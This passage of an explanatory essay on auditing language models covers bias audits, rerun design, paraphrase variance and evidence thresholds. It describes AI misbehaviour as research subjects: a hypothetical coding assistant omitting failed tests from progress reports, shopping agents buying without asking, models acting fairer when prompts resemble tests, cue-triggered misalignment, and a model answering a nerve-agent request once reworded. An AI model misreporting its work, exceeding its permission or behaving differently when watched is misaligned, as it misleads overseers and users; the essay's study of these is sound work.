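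Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the software on biases they had planted. They secretly instructed a model to favor particular groups or styles of writing, and the software found 34 of the 40 biases and got the direction right each time.

After correcting their statistics, Morla and colleagues found a small hiring effect in the same direction. In the four significant results, names that suggested White men scored lowest, by 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100. When the researchers wrote 12 new applicant profiles, those names again scored lowest in nearly every comparison that combined the prompt conditions, but the pattern was much less consistent within single conditions.

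Several audits using different materials have found that recent models tend to slightly favor women and minority applicants when they judge one application at a time. All of these audits state the applicant's identity or suggest it with an obvious cue such as a name or pronoun.

### Changing the cue

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways a user might reveal their race to a chatbot, using 14.8 million requests for medical, salary and legal advice. The cue was a first name, an explicit label, an earlier conversation or, for Black users, a translation of the question into African American English. The correct advice never depended on race.

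For each cue, the researchers measured how much the answers shifted from those to the same questions with no cue, then correlated these shifts across cues. Black and White versions of the same cue produced almost the same shifts, with a correlation of about 0.98, while different cues for the same group correlated at only about 0.66. The way a user revealed their race therefore mattered more than which race it was, though part of the 0.98 may come from the effect of adding any note about the user to the prompt. Conclusions about bias also depended on the cue. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues suggested that the model favored Black users and others suggested the opposite.

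Repeating the audit with new names would not have revealed the problem, because three lists with few names in common gave results that correlated at about 0.99. Campbell and Fiske would call this agreement between very similar methods.

Shafiei, Li and Tsvetkov (2026), in *Moral Safety in LLMs*, had models choose between two actions in an everyday dilemma, one of which was better for the person described. The prompt either stated the person's race and gender or gave the same information through a logic puzzle, with clues such as "A and B have the same gender." Replacing the stated identity with a puzzle raised the rate at which models turned against the person by 4.4 percentage points, but raised the rate at which they turned in the person's favor by only 0.9 points. It also changed which models looked safest. The shift remained when the researchers counted only the puzzles that the models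 had solved correctly.

Shafiei and colleagues call this performative compliance, meaning that a model acts fairly when a label makes the prompt resemble a fairness test. This may be right, but nearly every group seems to have fared worse with the puzzle. Men and White people did too, although the drop was larger for some groups than for others. The puzzle itself might make models harsher toward whoever they are discussing. An equally hard puzzle about the people's hobbies would help distinguish the two explanations.

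Realistic context can also change an audit's verdict. Morla and colleagues describe an experiment by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks in which telling models not to discriminate reduced bias in bare hiring prompts but stopped working when the prompts included realistic detail. An auditor who used only the bare prompts would have approved an instruction that fails in practice.

Context can also hide a bias. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) began with cases in which patients rated their own pain. Two of the four models copied the patient's number every time, so their answers could not show a difference between groups. A rerun would have shown the same equality. The researchers removed the ratings and started again.

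The full audit covered 17 models and gave the patient's race and sex either as a label or through a name. None of its 1,386 comparisons remained statistically significant after a correction for the study as a whole. Six were significant under a less strict correction, applied to small groups of comparisons within a single model, and in all six the model gave Black patients higher pain ratings than White men or offered them opioids more often. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often than asking the same question again. Differences in pain ratings were tiny, but the opioid results were less precise and do not rule out a modest bias.

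The study also shows why an audit needs several names for each group. Gemma 3 rated the pain of seven groups 0.13 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.01 points higher than Todd Walsh's, although both were presented as White men. If Greg Baker had been the only White man in the audit, the effect of his name would have looked like a bias against White men.

### What can an auditor certify?

The question matters legally because New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment systems as high risk. In June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to employers, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

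Vohra and Ravikiran argue that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests. A company might audit a model with one-at-a-time ratings and then use it to rank candidates in groups, which the audit didn't cover. Such a change may be harmless, but finding out requires a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran had models submit their decisions through software functions instead of text, they detected no difference.

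The certificate should also list the model's settings. In the same study, turning on step-by-step reasoning in two models reduced the rating advantage of Black names from 0.075 points to 0.009, although that comparison was exploratory. Young and Matthews found that reasoning made one DeepSeek model offer opioids 9 to 13 percentage points less often to patients in general. They recommend testing each configuration a hospital uses, because responses varied far more between configurations than between patients within any one configuration. For example, the same White male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% of responses from one configuration and 93% from another.

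A certificate should also state how small a bias the audit could have detected. A common US legal rule of thumb flags a hiring process if one group's selection rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's. In one of Morla and colleagues' tests, a Claude Sonnet model advanced 50.0% of applicants with White men's names and 64.6% of those with Black women's names. The ratio is 0.77, so the rule would flag the model. But the rule doesn't account for chance, and the test used only 24 invented profiles.

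An auditor could use Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring rankings to certify, for example, that five named models did not, on average, rank applicants with Black names 0.067 places or more below identical applicants with White names. The certificate would apply only to those models at temperature zero, with little or no reasoning, ranking four applications at a time with ties allowed. It would not cover lending, applicants who reveal their race through dialect, or the next version of any of the models.

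## How should reruns be designed to tell the two apart?

Suppose a coding assistant writes a progress report that leaves out a failed test. The assistant may tend to hide failures, or something in the request may have led it to leave this one out. Reruns can help decide between these explanations if the tester first predicts how each change to the test should affect the result.

### The steps in order

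1. State the property and the conditions under which it should appear. "The assistant is deceptive" is too vague to test, but "the assistant leaves out failed tests when a user asks for a progress report" is not. Lin recommends naming a property after the measured behavior unless there is evidence for something broader, so that "LLM selfhood", for example, becomes "self-referential response consistency". The tester should also record which comparison will count as the main result, and later disclose any wordings they tried and dropped.

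2. Repeat the test identically to fix the rate. Lin suggests 5 to 100 runs, depending on how much the answers vary, or stopping once the 95% confidence interval is narrow enough, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale.

3. Vary the wording and order. More identical runs can't replace this step. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) found that three to five repeats were nearly enough for stable estimates of how a model organizes values. But GPT-5.1's average profiles correlated across paraphrases at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

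4. Add edits that should change nothing and edits that should change the result. Renaming the software project shouldn't affect whether the assistant mentions the failure, but asking "Did any tests fail?" should. Lin cites a test of reasoning about false beliefs in which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was on a box instead of in it. An object on a box is in plain view, so the right answer should have changed.

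5. Reverse the answer scale or the order of the options, if the test has them, to expose response bias.

6. Switch to a different method. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, a test of how well assistants support people's control over their own lives, abandoned a multiple-choice format because models chose options that didn't match their open-ended answers. A new format can also uncover an ability. Lin describes a test of recognizing social blunders that GPT-4 failed when asked whether the speaker knew something, but passed when asked which was more likely.

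7. Have someone who hasn't seen the result write new scenarios. The original author may unknowingly reuse whatever produced it. The developers of a small Turkish model, described in *ufakzeka-1* (2026), realized that one of their safety tests used the same request template as their training data. On new wordings, the model refused only 34 of 64 dangerous requests. It refused to say how a nerve agent is made but answered when asked to explain the synthesis step by step.

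8. Test retrained copies where possible. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset. In the most extreme case, a copy's harmfulness score could be 0.73 or 0.82 depending only on the seed. Three copies of the released Turkish model failed a test of whether it knew its own identity 3, 9 and 18 times in 50 trials.

Training experiments also need placebos, such as fine-tuning on harmless data. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on harmless but unpopular aesthetic preferences, and a grader still classed 5.9% of the model's coherent answers as misaligned. A rate of 6% after training on harmful data would therefore be weak evidence that the harmful content caused the misaligned answers.

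### What each explanation predicts

The table shows the pattern to expect at each step under each explanation. For a trait, a bias, a scenario or chance, the result being tested is a behavior. For the two kinds of ability, the result is a low score that training might raise, and the last three rows describe what happens after training. An asterisk means that another explanation in the same row makes the same prediction.

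| Step | Lasting trait | Response bias | Scenario-made behavior | Hidden ability | Newly taught ability | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rerun | Recurs* | Recurs* | Recurs* | Still low* | Still low* | Rare |
| New wording or order | Recurs* | Recurs* | Recurs while the cue remains | May jump | Still low | Rare |
| Edit that shouldn't matter | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* | No change* |
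| Edit that should matter | Changes as predicted | No change* | Follows the cue | Jumps if the reason to hide goes | No change* | No change* |
| Reversed scale | Same meaning* | Same number or position | Same meaning* | Still low* | Still low* | No pattern |
| Different method or training | Recurs | Fades* | Fades* | High even without the answers | High only with the answers | Rare |
| Outsider's scenarios | Recurs* | Recurs* if the format is kept | Fades | High | Lower far from the training data | Rare |
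| Retrained copies | Usually recurs* | Usually recurs* | Usually recurs* | High again* | High again* | Rare |

These are tendencies, and there will be exceptions. For example, a behavior created by the scenario won't fade under a new method that happens to contain the same cue, and a trait that arose by accident in one training run won't recur in the other copies. The row of edits that shouldn't matter is included to measure how much the result varies when nothing relevant has changed, and it can't separate any of the explanations.

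Hidden tendencies, like hidden abilities, may not show under any ordinary rewording. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), models that passed standard tests still misbehaved when prompts contained cues that resembled the code-related data that had taught them to misbehave. They did so even after training on 10,000 examples of good behavior. A tester who suspects a particular trigger should therefore include it in the prompts.

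### How much of the spread comes from the wording?

Suppose the tester writes ten versions of the request for a progress report and runs each 20 times. The assistant leaves out the failed test in 60 of the 200 runs, or 30%. Treating the runs as independent gives a 95% Wilson interval of 24% to 37%.

Even if all ten wordings had a true rate of 30%, chance would make their observed rates differ. The expected standard deviation is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 20), or about 10 percentage points.

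But suppose the assistant left out the failure in 15, 15 and 16 runs under three of the wordings, and in only 2 runs under each of the other seven. The standard deviation between wordings is then 32 points. To find out how much of the variance comes from the wording, the tester subtracts the part that chance explains:

wording variance = observed variance between wordings − average of p(1 − p) / (n − 1)

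Here p is the observed rate for one wording and n is the number of runs per wording. Subtracting the chance part, 0.006, from the observed variance of 0.104 leaves about 0.10, so the true rates have a standard deviation of about 31 points across wordings. The 30% mostly reflects which wordings the tester chose. Seven wordings of the first kind and three of the second would have given about 57%. Treating the ten wordings as the sample, instead of the 200 runs, gives an interval of about 7% to 53%.

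If the observed spread had been 11 points, the variance between wordings would have been 0.012, and chance would explain all but 0.002 of it. Chance alone would produce a spread that large about a third of the time, so 30% would be a fair summary for wordings like these.

When the spread is large, the tester should then look for what the high-rate wordings have in common. If all three asked for a "quick" update, the tester could run all ten wordings with and without that word. The assistant might turn out to have a disposition to leave out failures when the user wants a short report, which is narrower than the disposition first suspected.

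*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes software that automates this kind of search. The software finds an odd behavior in ordinary use, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and samples new responses, typically 30 for each version. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 responses. When the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30. Renaming the inputs didn't change what the code did, so the model had evidently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic.

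Another of their cases looks like a real disposition with a narrow trigger. When converting code to MATLAB, a model replaced a user's data with a sine wave. It did the same in other MATLAB prompts they tested but never with R or JavaScript.

### Paraphrases, placebos and deliberate changes

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026) combined several of these steps in *Preference Is Not Permission* to study when shopping agents buy something without asking. They gave sixteen models a product, a customer's history and a standing instruction, then changed facts about the purchase, such as whether the product information addressed the customer's main concern.

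They also varied the instruction in three ways. Five versions ranged from an instruction to ask the customer about any doubt to "just buy the best match". Twenty-four paraphrases kept the meaning of one fairly permissive instruction. Eight placebo edits made only small changes, such as reordering clauses or adding "Please".

The deliberate changes had a large effect. When everything about the product was favorable, the models bought it 34% of the time under the most cautious instruction and 97% under the most permissive one. By comparison, a model's rate of buying on weak evidence typically had a standard deviation of 4 points across paraphrases, although for one model it was 22. The ranking of the models was fairly stable, with a median Kendall's tau of 0.82 and a minimum of 0.73, where 1 means two rankings are identical. No paraphrase made a model buy more often on weaker evidence than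 on stronger evidence.

Shimizu and colleagues report that the placebo edits, which should have changed nothing, moved behavior 3.8 times less than the deliberate changes. That figure compares variances (0.015 and 0.056). In standard deviations, the placebo edits had about half the effect of the deliberate changes, which is less reassuring. A few unstable models may account for much of the placebo edits' effect.

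Changing the facts by raising the price above the customer's stated limit cut purchases to 0.4%, so the models weren't buying everything. But when the change made the product a poor match for the customer's taste, they still bought it 89% of the time.

There is therefore good evidence that weak product information makes these models more cautious, and fairly good evidence that some are more cautious than others. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for how readily they buy, because that depends so much on the instruction. One model drafted all the paraphrases from a single instruction, so they cover a narrow range, and Shimizu and colleagues don't claim the results would hold under every phrasing.

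### What survives a new system prompt?

Sturgeon and colleagues ran a similar check on *HumanAgencyBench*, which scores behaviors such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. They gave nine models from 2026 the same 600 requests under four conditions: no system prompt, a prompt to be helpful, one to support the user's autonomy, and one to be direct and avoid unnecessary caveats. These are four of the models' average scores, as percentages:

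| Model | No system prompt | Helpful | Support autonomy | Be direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.9 | 73.9 | 78.6 | 72.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 71.3 | 69.1 | 83.2 | 66.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.2 | 47.7 | 56.7 | 35.5 |
| GLM-5.1 | 41.6 | 45.5 | 50.6 | 39.6 |

The "helpful" prompt had little effect, changing no model's score by more than 3.9 points. The gap between the autonomy and direct prompts was larger, ranging from 6.5 points for Sonnet to 21.1 for Gemini.

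The two Claude models stayed at least 21 points ahead of every other model in all four conditions, but the order of models with closer scores changed between conditions. Sonnet came first in three conditions and Opus in the fourth, while Gemini scored higher than GLM in three and lower under the direct prompt.

Prompts also changed some behaviors more than others. Scores for leaving important decisions to the user were 30 points higher on average with the autonomy prompt than with the direct prompt, and 51 points higher for DeepSeek V3.2. Scores for correcting misinformation were only 3 points higher. The autonomy prompt told models not to take control of important decisions, so part of the 30-point increase comes from models following that instruction, which may differ from what they do by default.

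### Which wordings should count?

Testers should draw the wordings from the situations the conclusion covers. If a company wants to know how its product behaves, it should use its own system prompt and real users' phrasings. A broader claim about the model needs prompts from several sources, since ten versions by one writer may all reflect that writer's habits.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* recommends that all wordings of a test share the same task, answer format, inserted content, level of reasoning and scoring method. In the paper's analysis of a multiple-choice benchmark, a fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many of the responses were cut off. The four valid wordings accounted for 2.7% of the variance in the overall score. Including the fifth and marking its cut-off answers wrong would have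 raised that share to 70%, making the benchmark seem far more sensitive to wording than it was.

Researchers usually have a model write the paraphrases and then check that the meaning is the same. For *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), Gemini rewrote 285 questions, and two other models judged each rewrite independently. The researchers kept 262 and found no change in meaning in the 50 paraphrases they read themselves. The four models they tested behaved much the same under the new wordings, though the researchers caution that this result doesn't extend to arbitrary rewording.

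Automatic checks of paraphrases have limits. *SPARTA* (2025) points out that the usual definition of a paraphrase, a different expression of the same meaning, is too broad for a model to apply reliably. Similarity scores can also miss a small change that matters, such as a dropped "not". *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) added a more direct check, in which three people judged whether each pair of prompts required the same task.

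A paraphrase can also be too close to the original. If the ten wordings differ only in punctuation, a small spread in their results proves little. Shimizu and colleagues had a model write about five times as many paraphrases as they needed, then used similarity scores to discard near-duplicates and paraphrases whose meaning had changed. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) likewise drops candidates that share too many words with the original.

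Strictly filtering paraphrases strengthens evidence of instability but weakens evidence of stability. If a model's behavior changes under paraphrases that several judges accepted, real users' looser phrasing will probably change it at least as much. But if the behavior stays the same, the filters may have removed the wordings that would have changed it.

### Where to spend the budget

In the progress-report example, running the same ten wordings more often would reduce the standard error of the average by only about 3%, even with unlimited runs. Using 40 wordings with five runs each would keep the total at 200 runs and cut the error nearly in half.

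The best number of runs per wording depends on how much it costs to write and check a new one. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, derive a formula for benchmark problems that also works for wordings:

runs per wording = √((chance variance / wording variance) × (cost of a wording / cost of a run))

In the example, the chance variance of a single run is about 0.12 and the wording variance is about 0.10. If adding a new wording takes as much of the budget as 20 runs, the formula gives about five runs per wording.

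Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 80% of the problems, so there was little chance variation to average away. Unlimited repetition would have narrowed the typical model's confidence interval by only 14% compared with a single run. They still recommend two or three runs of each problem in a pilot, because a single run can't separate chance from real differences between problems. They used a temperature of 0.3, and repetition would probably help more at higher temperatures.

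A pilot may show that the money should go to a different part of the design. In one safety benchmark analyzed in *Hidden Measurement Error*, the choice of grader accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score and prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Using three prompts and three graders cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the original cost. A much larger design, at 120 times the original cost, cut it by only another 5%.

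Testers can also save money by testing each kind of change separately instead of in every combination. Shimizu and colleagues did this with their paraphrases, placebos and deliberate changes, and used at most 37 instructions. Crossing the three sets would have required 24 × 8 × 5 = 960. But separate tests can't show whether, for example, a paraphrase matters only under a cautious instruction.

Checking the cause of one behavior can be fairly cheap. A full investigation with Karvonen and colleagues' software costs about $1 to $2 in model use. Checking by retraining a frontier model is far more expensive.

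### Why not require a reliability of 0.7?

A reliability coefficient depends heavily on what the tester compares, so a fixed cut-off such as 0.7 does not mean the same thing in every test. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), which studies how often models recommend brands, describes a small comparison that reached 0.80 with just two runs. One of the three models named many brands and the other two named almost none, so even a crude test could tell them apart.

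A coefficient can also be very low when agreement is high. Shimizu and colleagues asked people how far they would let an agent go in buying nonreturnable items. Pairs of people gave the same answer 71% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was only 0.03. Nearly everyone wanted the agent to ask first, which left little variation for the coefficient to measure.

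Nor does a high coefficient show where the result came from, as the anxiety scores from warm interviews illustrate.

A cut-off for the rate of a behavior has a similar problem. Gupta and colleagues rescored the same model outputs with different graders and rules, such as whether to count a score exactly on the threshold. The share classed as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, so the same outputs could pass or fail a 10% cut-off depending on how they were scored.

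Gupta and colleagues argue that the evidence researchers need should depend on the claim and on the consequences of being wrong. Seeing a behavior under one set of conditions may justify monitoring or further tests. To justify restricting a model's use, researchers should ideally show that the behavior causes harm across reasonable changes in prompts and settings. To support a claim about why the model behaves that way, they need experiments that change the suspected cause and rule out the alternatives.

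Critics of high standards of evidence reply that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries delayed regulation by calling for more evidence long after the harms were apparent. Gupta and colleagues accept that people may need to act on uncertain evidence but object to describing it as settled, which seems right. If an assistant leaves out a failure in 30% of runs, its developer could reasonably stop it from writing unsupervised progress reports, even if three wordings produced most of the cases, but should not announce that the assistant is deceptive.

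Testers can still set thresholds for a particular decision if they do so before seeing the results. For the coding assistant, the thresholds might be that it leaves out the failure in at least 20% of runs in most of an outsider's scenarios, and that asking directly about failed tests lowers that rate more than any placebo edit does.
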